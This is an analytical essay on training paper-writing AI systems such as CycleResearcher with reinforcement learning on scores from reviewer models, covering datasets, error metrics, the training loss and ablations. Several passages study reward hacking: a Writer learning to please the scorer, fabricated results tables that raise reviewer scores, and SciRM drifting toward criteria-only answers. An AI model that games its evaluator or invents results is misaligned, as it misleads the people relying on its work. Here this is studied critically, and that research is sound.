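# Training paper-writing agents with reinforcement learning on reviewer-model scores

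## Fitting a reviewer model to peer-review data

Some AI systems write research papers, and developers can train them by having a second language model grade their drafts. The model that produces the papers, ideas or plans is the Writer. The model that grades them is the reviewer model, which has usually learned from human peer reviews, and its grade is the reviewer score. Reinforcement learning uses this score as a reward, making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. (A reward model is any model that supplies the score for such training.) The Writer may learn to do better research this way, or it may learn only to write what the reviewer model scores highly.

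A Writer trained on scores can learn only as much about research as the scores reflect, so the work starts with the reviewer model. The training data comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its submissions with their reviews and ratings. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fitted a language model, CycleReviewer, to one year of this data. Given the text of a paper, CycleReviewer produces a set of reviews with an average score between 1 and 10. The team later trained a Writer, CycleResearcher, which writes papers from lists of references, to raise that average.

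### From ICLR 2024 to a reward

Weng and colleagues' dataset, Review-5k, holds 4,991 papers from ICLR 2024 and over 16,000 reviews. Each entry pairs a paper with its written reviews, the reviewers' scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, their overall ratings, and the verdict of a senior reviewer who had read the reviews. The team trained on 4,189 papers and kept 782 for testing, which together come to 20 fewer than the total. They used LaTeX source from the preprint server arXiv where a permitted copy existed, and otherwise converted the PDF to markdown.

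The reviewer model started as Mistral-Large-2, an open-weight model of 123 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned with LoRA-GA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Training ran for 12 epochs, or passes, over the same four thousand papers. In this stage the model learns by imitation, without reinforcement learning, to write the kind of reviews that ICLR reviewers gave each paper.

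Given a new paper, CycleReviewer writes a panel of reviews in order from the harshest reviewer to the kindest. Each simulated reviewer lists strengths and weaknesses and gives scores, including an overall score, where 5 means borderline rejection and 6 means close to acceptance. A simulated senior reviewer then summarizes the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. The reward is the simple average of the overall scores.

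Weng and colleagues chose the fixed order to keep the reviews from all coming out alike, and it seems to work. Across accepted papers the lowest simulated score averages 3.91 and the highest 6.98, a range of about 3.1 points. Human panels at ICLR differ by about as much: *DeepInstructor* (2026), a paper on the automatic evaluation of research ideas, gives an average range of 3.1 between a submission's highest and lowest rating. But the simulated reviewers are not independent of each other. The model writes each review with the earlier ones in its context, so a misreading in the first can run through the whole panel, and averaging will not remove it. (Averaging over separately trained reviewer models, which some propose as a safeguard, is a different thing.)

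### What the accuracy figures measure

No one can observe a paper's true quality, so Weng and colleagues measure error against a substitute. Following *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), a study of whether authors' rankings of their own submissions can correct review scores, they pick one reviewer at random and treat the average of the other reviewers' scores as the truth. The proxy mean squared error (proxy MSE) is the squared difference between a score and this average, averaged over papers. The proxy mean absolute error (proxy MAE) uses the absolute difference instead. One formula in their main text uses the maximum of the other scores instead of the average, which is evidently a mistake, since the surrounding text and the appendix both use the average.

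On the test papers, CycleReviewer has a proxy MSE of 1.43 and a proxy MAE of 0.92, compared with 2.34 and 1.16 for a single human reviewer. Weng and colleagues state the improvements as 48.77% and 26.89%, but the values in their table work out to 38.9% and 20.7%. On accept-or-reject decisions, CycleReviewer is right for 74.24% of papers and the human reviewer for 75.40%. The general-purpose models in the same comparison did much worse on scores, with a proxy MSE of 3.02 for Gemini-1.5-pro and 6.61 for GPT-4o.

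The human figure and the model's figure both contain noise that belongs to neither. The stand-in is an average of a few opinions, so it misses the truth too. Write each review score as the paper's quality plus an independent error with variance σ², and suppose four reviews per paper. The lone reviewer contributes σ², the average of the other three contributes σ²/3, and the two add up:

σ² + σ²/3 = 2.34, so σ² ≈ 1.76 and σ²/3 ≈ 0.59

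CycleReviewer's scores are compared with the same stand-in. Subtracting the stand-in's noise leaves the model's own squared error of about 0.85, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.9 points.

Four reviews per paper is roughly right for ICLR as a whole. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports an average of 3.8 per submission in 2023, and *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) reports 4.1 for 2025. Review-5k seems to have fewer, about 3.2 per paper (16,000 reviews of 4,991 papers). With three reviews per paper, the same calculation gives σ² = 1.56, a stand-in noise of 0.78 and a model error of 0.65.

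The published table allows a check on this. It also scores CycleReviewer against the average of all the reviewers, with none left out, and there its error falls from 1.43 to 1.25. Under the assumptions above the drop should equal 2.34/n² for n reviews per paper. A drop of 0.18 implies an n of about 3.6 and an own error near 0.78, which sits comfortably between the two estimates. The gap between human and model, 0.91, comes out the same whatever n is, because the stand-in's noise cancels in the difference. (That holds for squared error. Absolute error has no such tidy cancellation.)

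This calculation assumes that reviewers err independently, which is not quite true. ICLR reviewers read each other's reviews and revise their own. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of noise in ICLR reviewing from 2017 to 2025, cites a measurement in which disagreement shrank by roughly 9 to 10% after rebuttal, with co-reviewers' scores among the strongest predictors of a reviewer's final score. In 2020, reviewers agreed exactly on 23.7% of papers, compared with the 19.2% expected under the study's own model, which omits this convergence. The calculation treats any error a panel comes to share as part of the paper's quality, so the 0.85 is the model's distance from what a panel would settle on, including its fashions and mistakes.

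A given score also does not mean the same thing in every research area. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) covers 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and finds that acceptance rates range from 18.3% to 46.0% across topics. Topic helps predict acceptance even after accounting for score and year. A model fitted to raw scores from all areas at once therefore has a target whose relation to the final decision varies by topic, though the findings do not show that papers with equal scores differ in quality.

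### How much of the accuracy is discernment

A program can get a low error while ignoring the paper. If it gives every paper 5.53, the average rating in the test set, its squared error is V, the variance of quality between papers. A human who reads the paper carefully still has a squared personal error of 1.76. The constant guess therefore has a lower error than the human whenever V is below 1.76, which happens when two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlate at less than 0.5.

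Two reviewers' scores for the same paper may well correlate at less than that. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* describes the agreement between reviewers of the same ICLR 2023 paper as surprisingly low, and reports a correlation of only 0.161 for a smaller neuroscience conference. In the ICLR data that *DeepInstructor* tabulates, 33.9% of reviewer pairs gave the same score and 19.7% were four or more points apart, which implies a noise variance of at least 2.5 on that scale. An individual reviewer is therefore a weak baseline. CycleReviewer, at 0.85, does about as well as the average of two human reviewers would (1.76/2 = 0.88), and a constant guess could conceivably do as well.

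The published table doesn't compare CycleReviewer with a constant guess, which is the comparison I would most like to see. CycleReviewer beats the constant guess only if V, the variance in paper quality, exceeds 0.85 (0.65 on the three-review reading), which corresponds to a correlation between reviewers of about 0.3. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) gives an estimate of V for ICLR 2020, but it is hard to use. It reports a standard deviation of 2.95 for paper quality and 1.72 for reviewers. Taken literally, V would be 8.7, and ratings would have to cluster near the two ends of a ten-point scale. If the numbers are really variances, V is 2.95, and CycleReviewer would have removed about 70% of a constant guess's error, provided the 2020 spread still held in 2024. The paper may also have reported the same quantity twice, since 2.95 is almost exactly the square of 1.72. I would not rely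 much on any of these readings.

Other figures do suggest that CycleReviewer can tell accepted papers from rejected ones to some extent. Four of the general-purpose models in the comparison (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet) have decision accuracies between 48% and 53% and macro F1 scores, which average F1 over both classes, between 32 and 35. A model gets scores like these when it gives nearly every paper the same verdict and the papers are split about evenly between the two classes. A constant verdict would therefore be about 50% accurate, and CycleReviewer's accuracy of 74.24% is well above that.

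Weng and colleagues also find that the distribution of CycleReviewer's average scores matches the human one in shape and variance, with most papers between 4 and 7. They take this as strong evidence of meaningful judgment, but the match alone is not, because shuffling the scores at random among the papers would leave the distribution unchanged. Combined with CycleReviewer's squared error of 0.85, the match does show that the scores track something. Shuffled scores with the human spread would have an error of 2V plus the noise of a four-person average (about 0.44), where V is the variance in papers' underlying scores. For that sum to be as low as 0.85, V would have to be around 0.2, which would mean that reviewers agree on almost nothing.

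However, the model does not predict the decision better than a human reviewer. Its proxy MSE is nearly 40% lower, but its accuracy is about one percentage point worse. One would expect this pattern if much of the improvement in MSE came from avoiding extreme scores. The accuracy comparison favors the human reviewers, though, because each reviewer's own score contributed to the decision.

Some of the accuracy could also come from leaked acceptance decisions, although this is conjecture. Researchers have more reason to post LaTeX source for accepted papers, and the header of a final version can state that the conference accepted it. The published recipe for Review-5k uses arXiv source where it exists and includes no step that would rule out such a leak.

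None of these measures is quite right for training a Writer, because the reward has to rank drafts that the Writer produced from the same list of references. Squared error would penalize a reviewer model that ranked every paper perfectly but scored each one two points too high. It also doesn't show whether a draft scored 5.4 is better than one scored 5.1. With a typical error of 0.9 points, that difference carries little information unless the model errs in the same direction on both drafts and the errors cancel, and proxy MSE doesn't measure whether they do.

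### What lies outside the model's view

CycleReviewer processes only text, so a plot that contradicts its caption has no effect on the score. It also has no literature search. Weng and colleagues give its knowledge cutoff as January 2024 in one place and December 2023 in another, and the Writer's as April 2024. They acknowledge that CycleReviewer therefore has trouble judging a paper's novelty, since the most similar work may have appeared after its cutoff.

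The more serious gap is that a results table looks the same whether or not anyone ran the code. Human reviewers seldom check whether the code was run either, but they can rely on authors signing their results and having something to lose if they invent them. Reviewers have no such assurance in the environment where Weng and colleagues trained their Writer, because the Writer makes up its experimental results by design to save time.

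The reviewer model's accuracy on human papers may not carry over to machine-written ones. It learned which features go with high ratings among papers that people wrote and thought worth submitting. In those papers, a careful ablation study (a test of what happens when parts of a method are removed) usually indicates careful work, because people normally have to run the experiments to get the table of results. A language model can produce the table without running them, and the table still raises the score even though it is no longer evidence of careful work. The error of 0.85 is an average over human submissions, so it doesn't limit how large the error can be on machine-written papers.

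A reviewer model can evidently predict ratings tolerably well while missing almost every logical error planted in a set of papers. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, used 115 papers in which earlier researchers had each planted one logical error, in a finding, a result or a conclusion, and left the rest as polished as before. They retrained CycleReviewer's design on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller base model, and its reviews mentioned the planted error in 2% of cases. On ordinary papers, the same retrained model's scores were within about 1.4 points of the human average. The original 123-billion-parameter model might do better, and the retrained model may have lowered its scores for errors that its reviews didn't mention.

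### Other designs

Later reviewer models differ in their training data and training goals. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from much the same group as CycleReviewer, breaks reviewing into stages. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) introduces SciRM, which scores scientific writing against criteria that the user supplies. ProReviewer, built by Fang and colleagues, gathers evidence from the paper as it reviews. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a literature search.

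| Model | Training data | Target | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer, 123B | 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers | Human reviews, scores and decision | Proxy MSE 1.43, proxy MAE 0.92, decisions 74.24% |
| DeepReviewer, 14B | DeepReview-13K, with structured annotations | Staged review with literature retrieval | Win rates of 88.21% over OpenAI's o1 and 80.20% over DeepSeek-R1 |
| SciRM, 7B | Related-work sections and peer reviews with quality labels | Correct mark on a stated criterion | Highest accuracy in its comparison on every aspect of review usefulness |
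| ProReviewer, 8B | 4,011 ICLR 2025 papers (including validation) | Evidence-backed review, score near the human average | Score alignment 0.88, planted errors found 27% |
| InternReviewer, 30B | 72,000 examples from 184,857 review-rebuttal pairs | Similarity to human reviews, verifiable citations | No paper scores; annotators preferred it to human reviews in 85% of comparisons |

Almost none of these accuracy figures are comparable. DeepReviewer's win rates are for whole reviews, and Zhu and colleagues' claim that it outperforms CycleReviewer refers to a 70-billion-parameter version of CycleReviewer, not the one in Weng and colleagues' accuracy table. Fang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by retraining both designs on the same data and base models. Their measure, score alignment, is one minus the average error as a share of the rating scale. DeepReviewer's design reached 0.85 and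 CycleReviewer's 0.84, which correspond to average errors of roughly 1.35 and 1.45 points on a nine-point range. DeepReviewer's more elaborate procedure therefore improved score accuracy very little.

ProReviewer's 0.88 corresponds to an error of about 1.1 points. This is larger than the original CycleReviewer's error of 0.87 points against the average of all reviewers, but ProReviewer's test was harder. Fang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one year's papers and tested it on the next year's, while Review-5k draws its training and test sets from the same conference.

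ProReviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes, which it updates as it reads. Every strength and weakness in the final review has to cite entries in that log. The model is first trained to imitate a larger model, then trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each output relative to others for the same prompt. The reward covers valid actions, completeness, depth and closeness to the average human score. Two human auditors found that 98.3% of the review points followed from the log entries they cited and that 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper, with misread tables among the main failures. ProReviewer caught 27% of planted errors, while the best competitor, a prompted model with 397 billion parameters, caught 21%. ProReviewer has no access to figures or, in its main version, to other literature.

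When Fang and colleagues ran their procedure on the 397-billion-parameter model without any training, it produced the best reviews on all four quality measures but had the worst score alignment, 0.72 against 0.78 to 0.83 for the other systems. Writing a good review and predicting the panel's score are partly separate skills, and a Writer trained on the score benefits only from the reviewer model's skill at prediction.

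Su and colleagues left the ratings out of their data altogether. They argue that recorded scores usually date from after the rebuttal, so they may no longer match the first-round reviews. Fang and colleagues dealt with the same problem by matching each initial submission to its initial scores. InternReviewer's reward combines similarity to a human review of the same paper with points for format, search behaviour and citations. The model searches an index of 593,092 computer-science papers, and a single citation that does not appear in its search log lowers the reward by a full point. This addresses the missing literature, but the check confirms only that the model retrieved the cited paper, not that the paper supports the criticism. For comparison with the preference figure, the untrained base model already won 80% of its comparisons with human reviews, and GPT-5.2 won 90%.

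SciRM is the furthest from predicting a conference score. Its input includes the criterion, a marking scheme and an example for each possible mark. Şahinuç and colleagues first reward it for giving the right mark. In a second stage, the model reconsiders its own reasoning, with the largest reward for correcting a wrong mark and the largest penalty for changing a right mark to a wrong one. They report that it also outperforms the baselines on tasks outside its training, such as judging revised paragraphs. In early runs, they noticed the model drifting toward answers that discussed only the scoring criteria, and they added a length penalty to stop this. Reward exploitation (also called reward hacking), in which a model gains reward without doing its task better, can therefore occur while the evaluator itself is being trained, before any Writer is involved.

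Of the five, only CycleReviewer has a documented Writer trained on its scores. In their survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give CycleResearcher as their example of a system that uses reviews to reward a manuscript's author; the other reinforcement-learning systems they describe train the reviewer. Su and colleagues suggest, as future work, that InternReviewer could supply a quality signal for generated manuscripts. Scientific Judge, which learned from citations, belongs to the related effort to train on ideas instead of whole papers. The best-documented evidence on training a paper writer this way therefore rests on CycleReviewer's design, which caught the fewest planted errors in Fang and colleagues' test.

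## Training the writer on reviewer scores

Weng and colleagues first trained their Writer, CycleResearcher, to imitate published papers. It then wrote its own drafts, and the team used CycleReviewer's scores to make high-scoring drafts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. They did this with three open-weight models, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and Mistral-Large-2 (123 billion). Mistral-Large-2 is also CycleReviewer's base model.

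### Imitating published papers

For the imitation stage, the team assembled Research-14k, a dataset of papers accepted at large conferences in machine learning, language processing and computer vision between 2022 and 2024. They removed comments and acknowledgements from each paper's LaTeX source and fetched the abstracts of the works it cites from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. Mistral-Large-2 then wrote outlines of each paper's parts, and the team placed each outline before the text it covers. Each finished example has a reference list with abstracts as input and the paper with its outlines as output. The output averages 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

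Research-14k has 12,696 training examples and 802 test examples, and the test papers came out later than the training papers. It isn't clear how many different papers these examples come from. Weng and colleagues describe collecting 7,725 papers and then filtering some out, which would yield 13,498 examples in total only if some papers supplied more than one. But in their ICLR 2025 slides, they report about 14,000 accepted papers.

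CycleResearcher writes in the same alternating order. It first outlines the motivation and main idea, then uses that outline to write the title, abstract, introduction and method. Next, it outlines the experiments and their results and writes the experimental section. Finally, it analyzes the results and writes the conclusion. A script could join the pieces into one LaTeX file.

The reference list comes from a real paper, so a person has already picked the topic and found the relevant work, and the list will often show which datasets and competing methods the original authors used. CycleResearcher's papers cite 37.8 works on average, compared with 8.2 for AI Scientist, an earlier system that prompts commercial models to carry out a research project and write it up. Weng and colleagues attribute this partly to the structured input, and one would expect a model that starts with a bibliography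 to cite more.

The imitation stage ran for 12,000 steps of 16 examples each, or about 15 passes over the data. According to the slides, this took about a month on 32 H100 GPUs, though the paper mentions only eight GPUs. The 12-billion-parameter (12B) model could process up to 32,000 tokens at once and the two larger models 24,000, so the team cut longer examples at random. Since the average output alone is longer than 24,000 tokens, the larger models must have trained on only part of many papers.

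### Invented results

CycleResearcher made up the experimental results in its papers, as Weng and colleagues required. They repeat this in their list of limitations, and on the project page they call the results "entirely fictional" and advise users to run the planned experiments themselves.

The CycleResearcher paper includes one example of a generated paper with real experiments. CycleResearcher-12B wrote the idea, the method and a plan for six groups of experiments, and OpenAI's o1-preview, working through AI Scientist, wrote the code. This cost about $20 and took six hours on one GPU. CycleResearcher then wrote the rest of the paper from the measured results. This was a demonstration, however. The drafts that CycleReviewer scored for training were written without running experiments, so CycleResearcher could report any lead for its method over competing methods.

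### From scores to pairs

For the preference stage, Weng and colleagues collected 4,152 recent machine-learning papers from arXiv and kept only their reference sections. Each reference list served as a prompt, and one round of training went as follows:

1. The team took a third of the data, to limit overfitting. If this means a third of the reference lists, it is 1,384 lists.
2. The current Writer produced three drafts from each list.
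3. CycleReviewer reviewed every draft and gave it an average score.
4. The draft with the highest score became the preferred member of a pair and the draft with the lowest score became the rejected one. The middle draft dropped out.
5. The Writer trained on the pairs for one pass, and the updated Writer produced the drafts for the next round.

On this reading, a round needs 4,152 new drafts. If these are as long as the papers in Research-14k, they total about 116 million tokens, and a 123-billion-parameter reviewer model then has to process all of them.

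The team sampled drafts at a temperature of 0.4. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. A token that is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is about 5.7 times as likely at 0.4. The lower temperature keeps the drafts coherent but leaves less variety for the reviewer model to choose from.

The method Weng and colleagues call reinforcement learning differs from the textbook version, in which the size of the reward affects the update. Here CycleReviewer's score only determines which draft is preferred. The data is also fixed within each round, so the Writer learns from drafts it wrote before that round's training started. Sampling new drafts between rounds partly makes up for this, and the team describes the method as approximately online.

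### The loss

The team trained on the pairs with SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) designed as a simpler alternative to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO measures how much more likely an output is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy. This requires running the copy as well, and the ratio doesn't determine which text the model generates. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

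SimPO drops the reference copy and uses the average log-probability per token directly. It needs an average because every extra token lowers the total. When the preferred answer is longer, training on totals would have to inflate its probability to offset the extra length, and Meng and colleagues found that this led to longer and worse text.

For one pair, the loss that Weng and colleagues minimize is:

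L = −log σ[ (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ] − λ · log π(y_w|x)

- x is the prompt, which here is the reference list with its abstracts.
- y_w is the preferred draft and y_l the rejected one. |y_w| and |y_l| are their lengths in tokens.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the Writer produces draft y from prompt x. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the draft's tokens.
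- β sets how strongly a difference in average log-probability counts.
- γ is the margin by which the preferred draft should lead.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- λ is the weight of the added likelihood term, which rewards the Writer for making the preferred draft likely in its own right.

Take a pair with β = 2 and γ = 1, where the preferred draft has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected draft −1.2. Leaving out the λ term for now:

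2 × (−1.0) − 2 × (−1.2) − 1 = −0.6, and −log σ(−0.6) ≈ 1.04

The preferred draft's tokens are already, on average, about 1.22 times as likely (e^0.2) as the other draft's. The loss is still high because this lead is smaller than the margin requires. The loss would be 1.31 if the two drafts were equally likely, and it falls to 0.69 once the difference in average log-probability reaches γ/β, or 0.5. It keeps shrinking as the difference grows further.

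These values are illustrative, but they lie within the ranges Meng and colleagues recommend (2.0 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ). Weng and colleagues' method section doesn't give the number of rounds or values for β, γ or λ.

The formula also implies that the Writer learns little from any one pair. In a preferred draft of 10,000 tokens, the preference term pushes up each token's log-probability with a weight of about 0.00013 (β times 0.65, divided by the length). This weight is the same for every token, so the tokens describing a well-chosen control experiment get the same credit as those in a clumsy related-work sentence. The Writer can learn which features go with high scores only from many pairs.

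### Why the likelihood term matters

The preference term depends only on the difference between the two drafts' averages, so training can lower it by making both drafts less likely, as long as the rejected draft's average falls further. Suppose the preferred draft's average in the example drops from −1.0 to −1.5 and the rejected draft's from −1.2 to −2.2. The loss falls from 1.04 to 0.51, even though the Writer has become less likely to produce the draft that CycleReviewer preferred. The lost probability has to go to other text, which CycleReviewer may never have scored.

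The likelihood term counteracts this by directly raising the probability of the preferred draft. Used alone, it would train the Writer to imitate the best of three drafts. When Weng and colleagues removed it, the Writer began to repeat itself and make serious errors.

As printed, the term uses the draft's total log-probability, not its average. For a 10,000-token draft at −1.0 per token, it would equal 10,000λ, while the preference term would be about 1. Either λ was tiny or the code divides by length. If the code divides by length and λ is 1, the two terms raise the probability of the preferred draft's tokens about equally (0.0001 and 0.00013 per token), and only the preference term lowers the probability of the rejected draft. These two setups would train the writer quite differently, and the published formula doesn't show which one the team used.

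### Can the reviewer model tell the drafts apart?

CycleReviewer's accuracy was measured on different papers by different authors, but the training pairs depend on how well it ranks drafts that one model wrote from the same references.

How often CycleReviewer ranks two drafts correctly depends on how strongly its errors on them are correlated. For a rough calculation, suppose that the drafts truly differ by 0.3 points and that CycleReviewer's error on each has a standard deviation of 0.9, about the size of its error on human papers. If the errors are independent, it scores the better draft higher 59% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.9, because the drafts share a topic and style that it misjudges in the same way, most of the error cancels in the comparison and it scores the better draft higher 77% of the time. No published measurement shows which case is closer to the truth.

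The drafts may also differ more than expected at such a low temperature. A few different words in the first outline can lead to a different main idea, which then shapes the rest of the paper. CycleReviewer would then be comparing two different papers on one topic, which is closer to its training task.

The procedure has no minimum score difference. With four simulated reviewers, changing one overall score from 5 to 6 raises the average by 0.25, which could be enough to decide which draft in a pair is preferred. That pair would count as much as one whose drafts are two points apart. Meng and colleagues also paired the best and worst outputs when they trained chat models, but they sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.8, which gives the scoring model a wider range of answers to score.

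Random mistakes of this kind make training less efficient, but the harm is limited because, over thousands of pairs, they don't bias the Writer in any particular direction. Consistent mistakes are worse. If CycleReviewer slightly overrates some turn of phrase, that phrase will appear more often in preferred drafts in every round, and the Writer will learn it as readily as anything else.

### Training on the front half of a paper

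The preference stage had a tighter length limit than the imitation stage. Weng and colleagues cut the ends off texts longer than 18,000 tokens for the 12B model and 10,000 for the 72B and 123B models. If the drafts are as long as the examples in Research-14k, these limits keep about 64% and 36% of each draft, respectively.

The cut mostly removes the experiments, results and conclusion, because CycleResearcher writes those last. CycleReviewer takes a complete paper as input, so a draft may be preferred over the other in its pair because of an impressive results table. The loss then raises the probability of the draft's introduction and method section, even though they did not affect that preference. If the table was cut, the Writer gets no direct signal about it.

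The problem could be worse than these percentages suggest. The description gives a limit on text length, but it is unclear whether the prompt counts towards it. If it does, forty abstracts of about 200 tokens each would take up 8,000 tokens, and the larger models would be learning from little more than the opening outline and abstract. Shorter drafts would reduce the problem, but Weng and colleagues don't report the drafts' lengths.

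### Scores in simulated review

After training, the team had CycleReviewer score papers from each Writer and from three other groups. Two of these groups were written by humans, the conference-accepted papers in the Research-14k test set and 955 arXiv preprints from September 2024. The third group was ten papers that AI Scientist wrote with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

| Papers | Average reviewer score | Accepted by CycleReviewer |
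|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | not reported |
| CycleResearcher-72B | 5.38 | 33.64% |
| CycleResearcher-12B | 5.36 | 35.13% |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 29.63% |
| CycleResearcher-123B | 5.13 | 21.19% |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |

(Weng and colleagues list 100% acceptance for the conference papers, but this is the conferences' decision and not CycleReviewer's.)

By these numbers, two of the three Writers produce papers slightly above the level of human preprints. Weng and colleagues wrote in an early abstract that CycleResearcher was "surpassing the preprint level", but in the abstract on the ICLR site they claim only "some competitiveness in terms of simulated review scores".

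The more careful wording is better because the comparison favors CycleResearcher in several ways. CycleReviewer scored the papers, and CycleResearcher had been trained to raise CycleReviewer's scores. The human authors also had to report the results they got, while CycleResearcher could invent its own. AI Scientist had to report real results too, since it runs code for its experiments, and an average over ten papers is weak evidence for any comparison. CycleReviewer also can't process figures, so it may underrate human papers that rely on them. The generated papers aren't necessarily bad, but a lead of 0.12 points over preprints can't establish that they are as good as the preprints.

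Larger models did no better, with the 72B model scoring about the same as the 12B model and the 123B model scoring lowest. This could be partly because truncation was more severe for both larger models at both stages, but that wouldn't explain why the 72B model did so much better than the 123B one. There is also no sign that the 123B model benefited from sharing a base model with CycleReviewer, as it might have if the reviewer model gave higher scores to text like its own.

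### What reinforcement learning added

Weng and colleagues tested the parts of their procedure by leaving them out one at a time, using the 12B model:

| Version | Average reviewer score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 5.36 | 35.14% |
| Without repeated rounds | 5.21 | 32.91% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 5.12 | 29.80% |
| Without the likelihood term | 4.91 | 12.03% |

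Reinforcement learning added 0.24 points to CycleResearcher's score. The model trained only to imitate published papers already scored 5.12, well above AI Scientist and 0.12 below the preprints. Most of CycleResearcher's ability to write papers that CycleReviewer rates like conference papers therefore came from imitation.

If "without repeated rounds" means a single round of preference training, that round added 0.09 points and the later rounds another 0.15, so resampling from the updated Writer seems worth the extra computation. The most important result is perhaps in the last row, where the Writer trained without the likelihood term scored 0.21 points below the version with no preference training. Learning from CycleReviewer's preferences alone therefore lowered even the scores CycleReviewer gave the papers.

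The table gives no error bars or number of papers, so it's unclear whether the 0.24 difference is due to chance. If each average covered 100 papers whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.1, and 0.24 would probably not be chance. With 30 papers each, the standard error would be about 0.18, and chance would be a reasonable explanation. These estimates cover only variation between papers. Training the same model again from a different random start could also shift the average by an amount the table doesn't show.

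The acceptance rate is even less reliable. For the 12B model, it is 35.13% in the main results but 31.07% in the introduction and an appendix table. The appendix table has the same average score as the main results, 5.36, but slightly different averages for the harshest and kindest simulated reviewers (3.52 and 6.72, compared with 3.47 and 6.75). The two rates therefore seem to come from separate evaluations rather than a misprint. Weng and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with a gain of 5.34 percentage points, but if the model's rate is 31.07%, the gain is 1.27 points.

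*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of submission with language models as reviewers. Revising rejected papers once in response to the reviews raised the average score by 0.30 for 22 papers written by a language model and by 0.36 for 35 written by humans. Both gains are larger than CycleResearcher's gain from reinforcement learning, and neither required changing the writing model's weights. The comparison is loose because the reviewer models differed and the sample included only papers that had scored badly. Some of these had scored low by chance, so a second review would have raised their average even without revision.

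The gain may be small partly because the preference stage involved so little training. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, 80 times lower than in the imitation stage. If the batch size stayed at 16, one round of 1,384 pairs would be about 87 updates, compared with 12,000 steps of imitation. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate is a crude measure of how far training can move a model's weights, and by that measure the imitation stage was about ten thousand times as large as one preference round. The 0.24-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how high a Writer could push CycleReviewer's score with more training. Best-of-n selection raised the score much further without changing any weights.

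### Later systems

No later system seems to have trained a writer of whole papers on reviewer scores by late 2026, though one may have escaped notice. *ReviewRL* (2025), which Wu and colleagues describe in their April 2026 survey as extending CycleResearcher's line of work, trains a reviewer instead. The reviewer's reward is highest when its rating matches the average human rating for a paper, and falls along a bell curve as the two move apart. It also receives a reward from a second language model and another for correct format.

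*ReviewRL* favored training papers that human reviewers had rated very high or very low, partly to stop the model from settling on ratings in the middle of the range. Such ratings can look accurate on average, but they would be useless for making pairs to train a Writer, since three drafts that all score 5.5 can't be sorted into better and worse.

*PaperCritic* (2026) also trains a reviewer to judge whether a paper is sound. The model writes its review one point at a time, with the earlier points in its context. In each cycle, the team freezes the model, uses it to review a batch of papers, and keeps the unfinished reviews, including the poor points. The model then proposes several next points for each unfinished review, and each proposal gets its own reward. CycleResearcher similarly alternates between sampling and training, but it gets one score for an entire paper. A Writer that got a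 separate reward for each section would have a much clearer signal about what to change, provided that a reviewer model could score sections reliably.

Su and colleagues trained a reviewer with several rewards at once. Its rewards for format and for proper use of the search tool levelled off within the first 100 training steps, and it also learned quickly to keep its citations consistent with its reference list. Its hallucination reward, which Su and colleagues connect with factual grounding, rose much more slowly and was still improving towards step 800. If paper writing follows the same pattern, a preference stage as short as CycleResearcher's would mostly teach the writer whatever is easiest to learn.

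The most similar system that works on whole papers is *APRES* (2026), which revises existing manuscripts to raise their predicted quality. It uses OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the text over several rounds, guided by a scoring rubric, without training either model. Systems built on commercial models usually work this way, whereas Weng and colleagues chose open-weight models so that they could train the Writer itself. *APRES* also differs in that it cannot rerun experiments, so it can improve how a paper presents its method and contribution but not the method's performance.

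## Training on ideas and plans instead of whole papers

Many of CycleResearcher's difficulties, such as truncated drafts and invented results, come from the length and content of a full paper. Other groups have trained the Writer on much shorter texts, either research ideas (a title and abstract, or a sketch of a method and its experiments) or research plans. A 750-word plan is about 1,000 tokens, less than a twentieth the length of a full paper, so the reviewer model can process several candidates for every prompt and the training update can cover the whole text. There is also no results section to invent.

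The drawback is that no one can tell from an idea whether it works. Reviewers have to guess the results that a finished paper would report, and a Writer trained on those guesses learns to produce ideas that look as if they would succeed.

### Separate scores for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness

*LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024), an early example of this approach, still relied on conference reviews. It trained small open-weight models to read a paper and propose a follow-up idea with a method and an experiment plan. Training began with imitation, using 1,000 ICLR papers. Llama 3 extracted each paper's central idea and identified the most important earlier work the paper built on, and the Writer learned to produce the idea from that earlier work.

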